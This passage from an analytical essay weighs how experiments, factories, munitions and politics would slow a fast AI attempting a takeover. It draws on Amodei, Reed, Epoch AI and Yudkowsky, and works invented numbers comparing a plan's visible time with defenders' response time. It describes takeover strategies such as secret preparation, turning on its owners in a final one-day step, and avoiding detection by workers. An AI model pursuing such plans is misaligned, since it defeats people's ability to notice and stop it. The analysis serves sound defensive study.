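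Firing sooner matters most when artillery crews are shooting at each other. A shell takes about a minute to fly 20 kilometres. Cutting the time to choose and assign a target from 20 minutes to one therefore cuts the time an enemy crew has to fire and leave from about 21 minutes to two. Boyd's theory applies well here, because a crew that stays too long may be hit before it can fire again.

Faster approval can also be less careful. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* reported in 2024, citing unnamed intelligence officers, that staff sometimes spent about 20 seconds reviewing a person an AI system had marked as a target, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. Israel's military disputed the report and said analysts checked each target independently. If the officers' account is correct, human review weakened for much the same reason as at the software company that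 He and colleagues studied, where people couldn't keep up with the extra output.

More analysis also doesn't correct an out-of-date record. In May 1999, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which they had mistaken for a Yugoslav arms agency. The embassy had moved several years earlier, but the databases meant to protect it still listed the old address. No AI was involved, but a program that searched those databases faster would have found the same wrong address.

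### Running out of things to fire

Once an army has more targets than munitions, finding targets faster doesn't let it strike more of them. Suppose a force has 3,000 missiles and builds another 300 a year. If it fires 30 a day, its stock lasts a little over three months. If AI lets it fire 300 a day, the stock lasts ten days. Either way, it fires about 3,300 missiles in the year. Faster targeting moves the strikes earlier, which could be decisive if the war ends within those ten days. In a longer war, the benefit comes mainly from choosing better targets.

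The war between the United States, Israel and Iran that began on 28 February 2026 put real stocks under this kind of strain. US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Its commander said that AI tools had shortened some work from hours or days to seconds, but that doesn't show how many targets American forces would have struck without them. After the April ceasefire, Mark Cancian and Chris Park of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that the US had fired roughly a third of its Tomahawk cruise missiles. It may have used more than half its stock of several other missiles, though many of these were defensive interceptors. They expected the stocks to take one to four years to recover.

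Artillery shells are much simpler to make than cruise missiles, but supply still limited how many Ukraine could fire. In early 2024, Ukraine's defence minister told EU governments that his forces could fire no more than 2,000 shells a day along the whole front. If hitting a target takes ten shells, that is enough for 200 targets a day, however many the software finds. The US Army took about three years to raise production of its main type of shell from 14,000 a month to about 40,000, and missed its goal of reaching 100,000 a month by late 2025. New production lines need buildings, machines and explosives, so they face the same delays as other factories.

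Politics also delayed deliveries of shells and bombs, and better targeting software could not have sped them up. President Biden asked Congress for more aid to Ukraine on 20 October 2023 and signed it into law on 24 April 2024, six months later. In May 2024, his administration held back a shipment of 2,000-pound bombs to Israel because it objected to their use in the crowded city of Rafah. Israel received them only after Donald Trump took office in January 2025.

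### Waiting to learn what a strike did

Commanders also need to know whether a strike worked before deciding whether to repeat it. On 22 June 2025, American aircraft and a submarine attacked three Iranian nuclear sites in less than half an hour. Within days, the press reported a preliminary intelligence assessment that the strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by a few months. On 2 July, a Pentagon spokesman put the delay at one to two years. Part of the damage was deep underground, and international inspectors couldn't visit the bombed sites.

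This was an extreme case, because a satellite can often show within hours whether a bridge or a parked aircraft has been destroyed. But a government usually wants more than the destruction of one object. Israel reported striking more than 12,000 targets in the first 27 days of its war in Gaza, and the war continued until a ceasefire in October 2025, two years after it began. The number of targets struck per day is therefore a poor predictor of how soon a campaign will achieve its aim.

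### Whose fixed time mattered

The public record of these cases is selective. A company can't disclose an attack that it never discovers, and it has little reason to write a long report about one that its staff stopped in five minutes. Including the undiscovered attacks would make defenders look slower, while including the quickly stopped ones would make them look faster. Militaries and their suppliers also have reason to publicise how many targets they process but not how many they get wrong.

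The cases also lack a comparison group. No human team attacked Hugging Face in the same week to cheat on the same test, and no army has fought the same war both with and without AI. We therefore cannot know how much longer than 13 hours the takeover would have taken with slower agents, or with ten agents instead of 700. An exercise could measure the effect of speed by slowing the attackers by set amounts and keeping everything else the same, as Shin and colleagues did in Doom.

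The dates show that the attackers at Hugging Face had little fixed time once they had found a way in, while the defenders spent hours or days noticing, investigating and agreeing to act. In the military cases, the attacker had much of the fixed time, because it had to wait for munitions, damage reports and political approval. A full stockpile removes part of that wait at the start of a war, so the first days of an air campaign resemble a cyber attack more than the later months do.

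Those months also give the defender time to adapt. In the summer of 2022, Ukraine began using American rockets with a range of about 80 kilometres to destroy Russian ammunition depots near the front. Russia responded by moving its depots farther back. Ukraine then needed longer-range missiles to reach them, and choosing targets faster could not make up for the lack of range. It first used US-supplied longer-range missiles in October 2023, more than a year later.

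## Arguments and scenarios about a fast AI in a slow world

Nobody has observed an AI trying to take over the world, so forecasts of how long a takeover would take rest on arguments. Most forecasters accept that experiments, factories and governments would slow a fast AI down at some point, but they disagree about how long the delays would last and whether anyone could use them to stop the AI.

### Amodei's five limits

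In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei rejects two extreme forecasts. One is that very capable AI would transform the world within seconds or days. The other is that more intelligence would add very little, because missing data and social obstacles already limit the pace of progress. He suggests asking how much extra intelligence helps with a particular task when nothing else changes. A project that is waiting for an experiment may not benefit from another idea, just as an air force that has run out of planes doesn't benefit from another pilot.

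Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve. In the short run all of them are hard limits, but over a longer period a capable AI might find ways around some of them:

| Limit | Example | How an AI might loosen it over time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and each experiment may build on the last | Replace animal experiments with laboratory tests that need no animals |
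| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them | Build a bigger particle accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies orbiting one another soon become unpredictable | Hardly at all |
| Constraints from humans | Rules on clinical trials, people's habits, the behaviour of governments | Improve the trial system, or help create places with less bureaucracy |
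| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Not at all |

Complexity is a hard limit to overcome because errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. If a small error grows tenfold every week, a forecaster whose starting error is a thousand times smaller can predict only three weeks further ahead.

Amodei treats human constraints as limits on AI because he assumes the AI doesn't want to break laws or harm people. These constraints would limit an AI trying to take over only where people enforced them.

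Amodei expects powerful AI to achieve 50 to 100 years' worth of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. Some of these discoveries seem to have come late mainly because nobody had thought of them. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Better thinking might have saved much of that time, although hindsight makes the idea look easier to find than it was.

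He is even open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both are at least a hundred times the normal pace, but a single year may be too short to finish even one discovery, because each discovery needs a certain number of rounds of experiments and each round takes time. Suppose a discovery needs four rounds of three months. After eleven months, nobody has finished one, however many projects are running, but after ten years, thousands of parallel projects could each have finished ten in a row. A takeover plan may have only one chain of steps that matters, so a high rate of progress across biology is weak evidence of how long the plan would take.

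Better thinking can also shorten steps that look fixed. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need very many patients to detect the benefit. The number needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many patients. This shortens recruitment without any change in the rules.

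### Adoption at human speed

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which also had large effects but spread slowly. In their account, researchers improve AI methods, companies turn the methods into useful products, and people and organisations adopt the products, each at a different pace. The software companies studied by He and colleagues and by Demirer and colleagues fit this account, because AI sped up writing code much more than releasing finished products.

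However, this argument gives little reassurance about attackers, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. A hospital that wants to use AI has to buy a product, reorganise its work and satisfy regulators, but someone attacking the hospital can skip all of that. For misuse of AI, they therefore argue instead that defenders can use AI too and that society can prepare to withstand attacks.

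They estimate that restricting access to the most capable models would delay attackers by a few months at most, because openly available models catch up. Those months are useful only if defenders use them to repair weaknesses. For biological attacks, they point out that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can put checks on each of these. Physical steps protect people by taking time and by giving them places to intervene.

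Kapoor and Narayanan mostly discuss human attackers, and they consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea. But their concession also applies to an AI acting on its own, which, like a human attacker, wouldn't have to wait for hospitals to reorganise.

### Whether AI has to learn from the real world

A slow world may also limit how quickly an AI becomes capable. Many forecasters expect that once AI systems can do AI research on their own, they will improve one another inside a data centre until they surpass people at everything. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that such systems would mostly get better at passing tests. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

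Reed starts from the claim that AI systems get good at what they can practise. The internet holds an enormous record of programming work itself, but only descriptions of most other jobs and advice about them. Reed compares learning from these to learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. A more efficient way of learning doesn't help if the relevant data don't exist.

Simulations may not help either. To simulate a market, the AI would have to know what customers will want, which nobody knows until they choose. The AI also couldn't tell whether a simulation was realistic without checking it against the world. Reed cites SWE-bench, a collection of programming problems, as an example of a misleading test. Human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted.

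He compares an AI leaving the data centre with his own experience of *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He enjoys spending weeks planning every round, but within about five minutes the game no longer resembles his plan. One player's bad luck or bad judgement is weak evidence about AI, but it illustrates the real difficulty of planning against opponents who have their own plans and whose reactions he can't observe in advance.

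Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports both sides of a dispute over whether an AI could learn quickly after it left the data centre, as an intelligent person does in a new job. Tom Davidson of Forethought notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, far less than a self-driving car needs, and concludes that much more efficient learning must be possible. An AI that had learned law, games and drug discovery from simulations would probably have learned how to learn, and might then need only a little real data to master something new.

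Reed doubts that researchers, human or AI, could find such a method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, collecting enough data would take months, the first attempt to use it would fail, and such setbacks would add several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training exercises for AI companies, said the shortage of human experts already limits how fast his staff can produce good exercises.

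Neither side has direct evidence, because nobody has yet built an AI that learns as Davidson describes. Both accept that experiments that must run one after another would still cause delays. They disagree about whether AI would transform the world within months of automating its own research, or only after five years, twenty years or longer.

Reed's argument is more convincing for abilities such as winning over a government than for ones such as breaking into computers, where an AI can practise on real software and see immediately whether it succeeded. If he is right, people would get some warning, because an AI would have to show its growing skill at politics or war before it was good enough to win. But companies already sell AI systems to a huge range of customers, so much of the practice Reed considers necessary may happen without alarming anyone.

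### How hard the technology is to build

An AI takeover that depends on a new technology will take longer if that technology is harder to develop. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Epoch AI, 2026) says forecasters have spent much effort on how capable AI might become and almost none on how hard new technologies would be to develop. It quotes the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects a fast-growing population of superhuman AIs to produce near-light-speed spacecraft or *molecular nanotechnology*, machines that build things molecule by molecule, after a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI could improve very quickly, but isn't sure that enough capable AI workers could then develop such technologies in a couple of years.

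Epoch AI proposes that some researchers study the question one technology at a time. They would define the technology precisely, state how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what equipment they control, and estimate how long development would take. They would then repeat the estimate under different assumptions. If AIs that thought a hundred times faster cut development time from ten years to nine, thinking would clearly not be the main obstacle. Epoch AI knows of only one public analysis of this kind, Binder's estimate of how fast solar power could grow in an automated economy.

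Such analysis has sometimes worked. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could propel a rocket fast enough for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described how three satellites could relay signals around nearly the whole world, about 19 years before satellites did so. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples and that the failures might look much worse. Both men showed that something was possible but not when it would happen, and the timing of a takeover matters as much as its possibility.

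The method should be better at proving that something could happen quickly than at proving that it couldn't. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could develop nanotechnology in three years, more intelligent AIs could too. But if those expert-level AIs would need thirty years, more intelligent AIs might still find a quicker way that no human analyst had considered.

### Learning more from each experiment

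Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a civilisation thinking a thousand times faster than people wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. But in their reply on If Anyone Builds It, they argue that experiments would delay such a civilisation much less than one might expect, because a good thinker needs fewer experiments and can design quicker ones.

One suggestion is to replace a slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. Suppose a quick test is right 70% of the time. If 25 such tests run side by side and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if they all go wrong for the same reason, for instance because cells in a dish don't behave like cells in a body, 25 tests are no better than one.

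They also suggest testing many things at once and working out afterwards what the combined results mean. Suppose the laboratory that lost six months to a leaking gasket had listed a thousand possible causes. Its scientists could give each cause a ten-digit binary number and run ten experiments at the same time. The first experiment would fix every cause whose first digit is 1, the second every cause whose second digit is 1, and so on. The true cause's number would have a 1 for each experiment that worked and a 0 for each that failed, so a single round would identify it. This works only if there is one cause and the fixes don't create new problems.

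A planner can sometimes avoid a test by building something that works whichever theory is true. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that engineers designed the first GPS satellites to run their clocks with or without the correction that Einstein's theory requires. This was practical because only one question was uncertain. Ten independent yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and a single device can rarely allow for all of them.

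Their historical examples suggest that better thinking helps, but don't show how much. The Human Genome Project was expected to take fifteen years and finished two years early, after researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with much faster methods. The whole project still took only 13% less time than planned, partly because people first had to develop those methods.

Einstein completed his theory of gravity in 1915, but astronomers didn't confirm its prediction about the bending of starlight until an eclipse in 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers didn't need to wait, since the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. This is a good example of old data replacing a new experiment, but astronomers had precise records of Mercury, and planets follow a few simple laws. An AI that wants to know how a new drug affects the body, or how a government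 will respond to a threat, has much less evidence to work from.

Engineers spend longer thinking when experiments are expensive. They test new software constantly, but they check a space probe for years before launch and fit it with instruments they can control from Earth. A fast AI could do the same checking in much less time, but it would still have to build the probe and wait for it to arrive.

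### Yudkowsky on returns to speed

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes time as a resource that lets events happen one after another. Nobody could invent the transistor before somebody had discovered electricity, and Intel can't produce new generations of chips twice as fast by hiring twice as many researchers. Computers have a great deal of time in this sense. Yudkowsky estimates that a 2013 processor could carry out about 100 trillion sequential steps in a day, roughly a hundred times the number of statements in a conversation that had gone on without a break for the past 150,000 years.

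Yudkowsky then considered the objection that fast thought is useless without fast senses and hands. He granted that astronomers who thought twice as fast might not make discoveries any sooner, because they would still have to wait for a telescope. But he inferred that in most fields researchers' time is scarcer than instrument time, since most laboratories, unlike particle accelerators, close at night so that researchers can sleep.

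This doesn't show how much faster thought would speed up those fields, because once thinking is fast, something else limits progress. At Ginkgo, where GPT-5 planned the experiments, laboratory work and delays took up most of each 20-day round. Yudkowsky expected a rational AI to respond by investing in faster instruments, but he recognised that building them takes longer than rewriting a program.

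He compared this delay to one in the first nuclear reactor, in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Most come out immediately, but about 0.6% come out later, as the fragments break down. The reaction could not grow without these late neutrons, so the reactor's output doubled only every two minutes. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same growth per generation, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. In the same way, a few slow steps could hold back an AI that did everything else quickly.

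Yudkowsky answered that one purely intellectual advance might remove the delay. He argued that if an AI could work out the structure of proteins by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since become very good at predicting protein structures, but the kind of nanotechnology he meant hasn't followed. This is evidence that predicting protein structures doesn't lead quickly to nanotechnology. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because a superintelligence could do much more with the same predictions. AlphaFold also learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so even this advance depended on slow physical work.

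He concluded that a fast AI might spend most of its subjective time waiting, but that the wait could look short from outside. He suggested picturing a fast civilisation in a box with a slow internet connection, looking for the quickest way to get better tools. In a footnote, he imagined an AI that takes over the world in four days and complains of having waited 20,000 subjective years for an order of proteins. Such an AI would have to think nearly two million times faster than people. At 100 times human speed, four days would feel like a little over a year.

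### Ways to avoid waiting

An AI could choose a plan that relies on fast environments, such as computer networks and financial markets. OpenAI's agents took over several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours, and trading programs can complete thousands of decision cycles in a second. Whether fast environments are enough depends on what the AI needs. Stolen passwords directly help it take over more computers, but factories bought with money from trading still take months to build.

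A fast AI could also have many people work for it in parallel. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei points out that people already do a lot on behalf of others they have never met, and that an AI could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars. Sokolsky's objection to Critch, that people still work at human speed, applies to each worker separately, so a hundred crews can survey a hundred sites in the time one crew takes to survey one. They can't make a committee meet sooner, though. Hiring more people also makes a secret harder to keep. If each of a hundred workers has a 1% chance of reporting something suspicious, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

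While it waits, the AI could plan, but the value of the extra thought depends on how predictable the world is. A plan with ten points where any of three things might happen can unfold in 59,049 ways, and a fast AI could prepare for all of them. But if there is also a 20% chance at each point of something the AI hasn't thought of, the chance that its preparations still fit after all ten is only 11%. If they didn't fit, it would have to gather new information and plan again.

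### A plan that takes 1,000 days

An example with invented numbers shows how these arguments combine. Suppose a plan would take people 1,000 days, with every step on the critical path. Digital work, such as design and programming, takes 100 of those days. Steps that depend on people the planner doesn't control, such as officials and business partners, take another 200. Physical work, including experiments and construction, takes the remaining 700.

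An AI that thinks 100 times faster cuts the digital work to one day. The people it depends on take as long as before. If it also has enough equipment to do more of the physical work in parallel, it might halve that part:

| Type of work | Original plan | Faster thinking only | Faster thinking and parallel physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 100 days | 1 day | 1 day |
| Dependent on people | 200 days | 200 days | 200 days |
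| Physical | 700 days | 700 days | 350 days |
| **Total** | **1,000 days** | **901 days** | **551 days** |

The AI thinks 100 times faster but finishes the plan only 1.8 times faster. Most of the time saved comes from doing physical work in parallel, which people could also do with the same equipment. If the AI thought instantly, it would save only one more day.

People who disagree about takeover would change different numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clever planner to shorten physical work by much more than half. If that work took a tenth of its original time, the plan would take 271 days, 3.7 times as fast as the original. If the AI also didn't need the people, who account for 200 of those days, it would need only 71. But if organisations had to adopt new technology at the pace Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the 200 days might become 2,000. The AI would then need 2,351 days instead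 of 2,800, a reduction of less than a fifth.

### The time left to respond

Even a plan that takes 551 days may leave people no time to stop it if they notice it near the end. The *visible time* is how long the plan still has to run when people could first recognise it. Their *response time* is how long they need to recognise the danger, agree on what to do and do it. They can stop the plan if their response time is shorter than the visible time.

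Yudkowsky posed a similar question in 2013, when he asked at what stage an AI's actions would outpace governments, which react in weeks or months, and individuals, who react in seconds or minutes. The answer depends on which steps come last. The next table compares the original 1,000-day plan with the AI's 551-day version for four points at which people might notice it:

| When the plan becomes visible | Visible time, original and AI plan | 5-day response | 50-day response | 180-day response | Two-year response |
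|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 and 551 days | Stops both | Stops both | Stops both | Stops only the original |
| When the physical work starts, if it comes last | 700 and 350 days | Stops both | Stops both | Stops both | Stops neither |
| When a tenth of that physical work is left | 70 and 35 days | Stops both | Stops only the original | Stops neither | Stops neither |
| When the digital work starts, if it comes last | 100 days and 1 day | Stops only the original | Stops only the original | Stops neither | Stops neither |

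The AI's speed changes the outcome only when the response time falls between the lengths of time the two plans are visible. It makes no difference in any of the four cases for a government that needs 180 days to respond, which stops either plan if it notices early and fails if it notices late. Defenders who respond in five days can stop even the AI's plan during the last tenth of the physical work.

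The bottom row is different because the slow steps happen before anyone notices the plan. The whole plan is only 1.8 times faster than the original, but the part people can notice is 100 times shorter. An AI might spend years helping to build ordinary industry with its owners' approval and turn against them only in the final step, which takes a day. The slow steps would delay the takeover without giving people more time to stop it.

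An AI that expected resistance might prefer a longer plan. Suppose it could spend 500 more days secretly preparing better machines, which would then do the visible physical work in 35 days instead of 350. The plan would take 736 days instead of 551, but people would have only 35 days to respond once the visible work began. However, if people have a 5% chance each month of discovering the secret preparations, the longer plan raises the chance that they do so before the visible work begins from about 30% to about 70%.

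Defenders can shorten their response, too. If a government's 180-day response includes 20 days of analysis and 160 of negotiation, an AI that did the analysis instantly would save only 20 days. Agreeing in advance on who may shut down which systems could save much more. Officials were able to rescue Silicon Valley Bank's depositors in a weekend because they already had the power to do so.

### Three disagreements that decide the matter

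The estimates above depend most on whether an AI needs new physical capacity to take over. Amodei thinks a "country of geniuses" would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, and he isn't sure it would need bodies to do so. In the example, the AI would finish in 201 days if its plan needed no physical work, and in one day if it also needed no help from people.

A sceptic can reply that an AI that took over every computer network still wouldn't have complete control. It would need people to run power stations and replace broken chips, and they might refuse. It might persuade or threaten them into working, in which case it could take over first and build its own machines afterwards. But until it had enough machines, perhaps for several years at the rates Binder estimates for self-reproducing industry, it would depend on people who might turn against it.

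People also disagree about whether the early stages could stay hidden. Large factories are hard to hide from suppliers, power companies and satellites, but observers may not know what a factory is for, especially when companies are building data centres and robots for ordinary commercial reasons. Computer activity also leaves records, but better monitoring gives more warning only if somebody recognises what it shows. For example, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the agents responsible and let their test continue.

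Finally, the outcome depends on how much an AI could speed up physical work. Suppose defenders notice the plan when its last stage, the 700 days of physical work, begins, and they need 180 days to respond. Doing the work twice as fast isn't enough for the AI to win, but doing it four times as fast is, because the work then takes 175 days. If defenders can respond in 30 days, the AI has to work more than 23 times as fast.

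Tesla built its Shanghai factory two to four times faster than most companies build theirs, without advanced AI, so a fourfold gain in construction speed is believable. A 23-fold gain would probably require new methods of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to find, and the AI would need to find them before the physical work began. The research Epoch AI proposes could help show which technologies allow such a gain.
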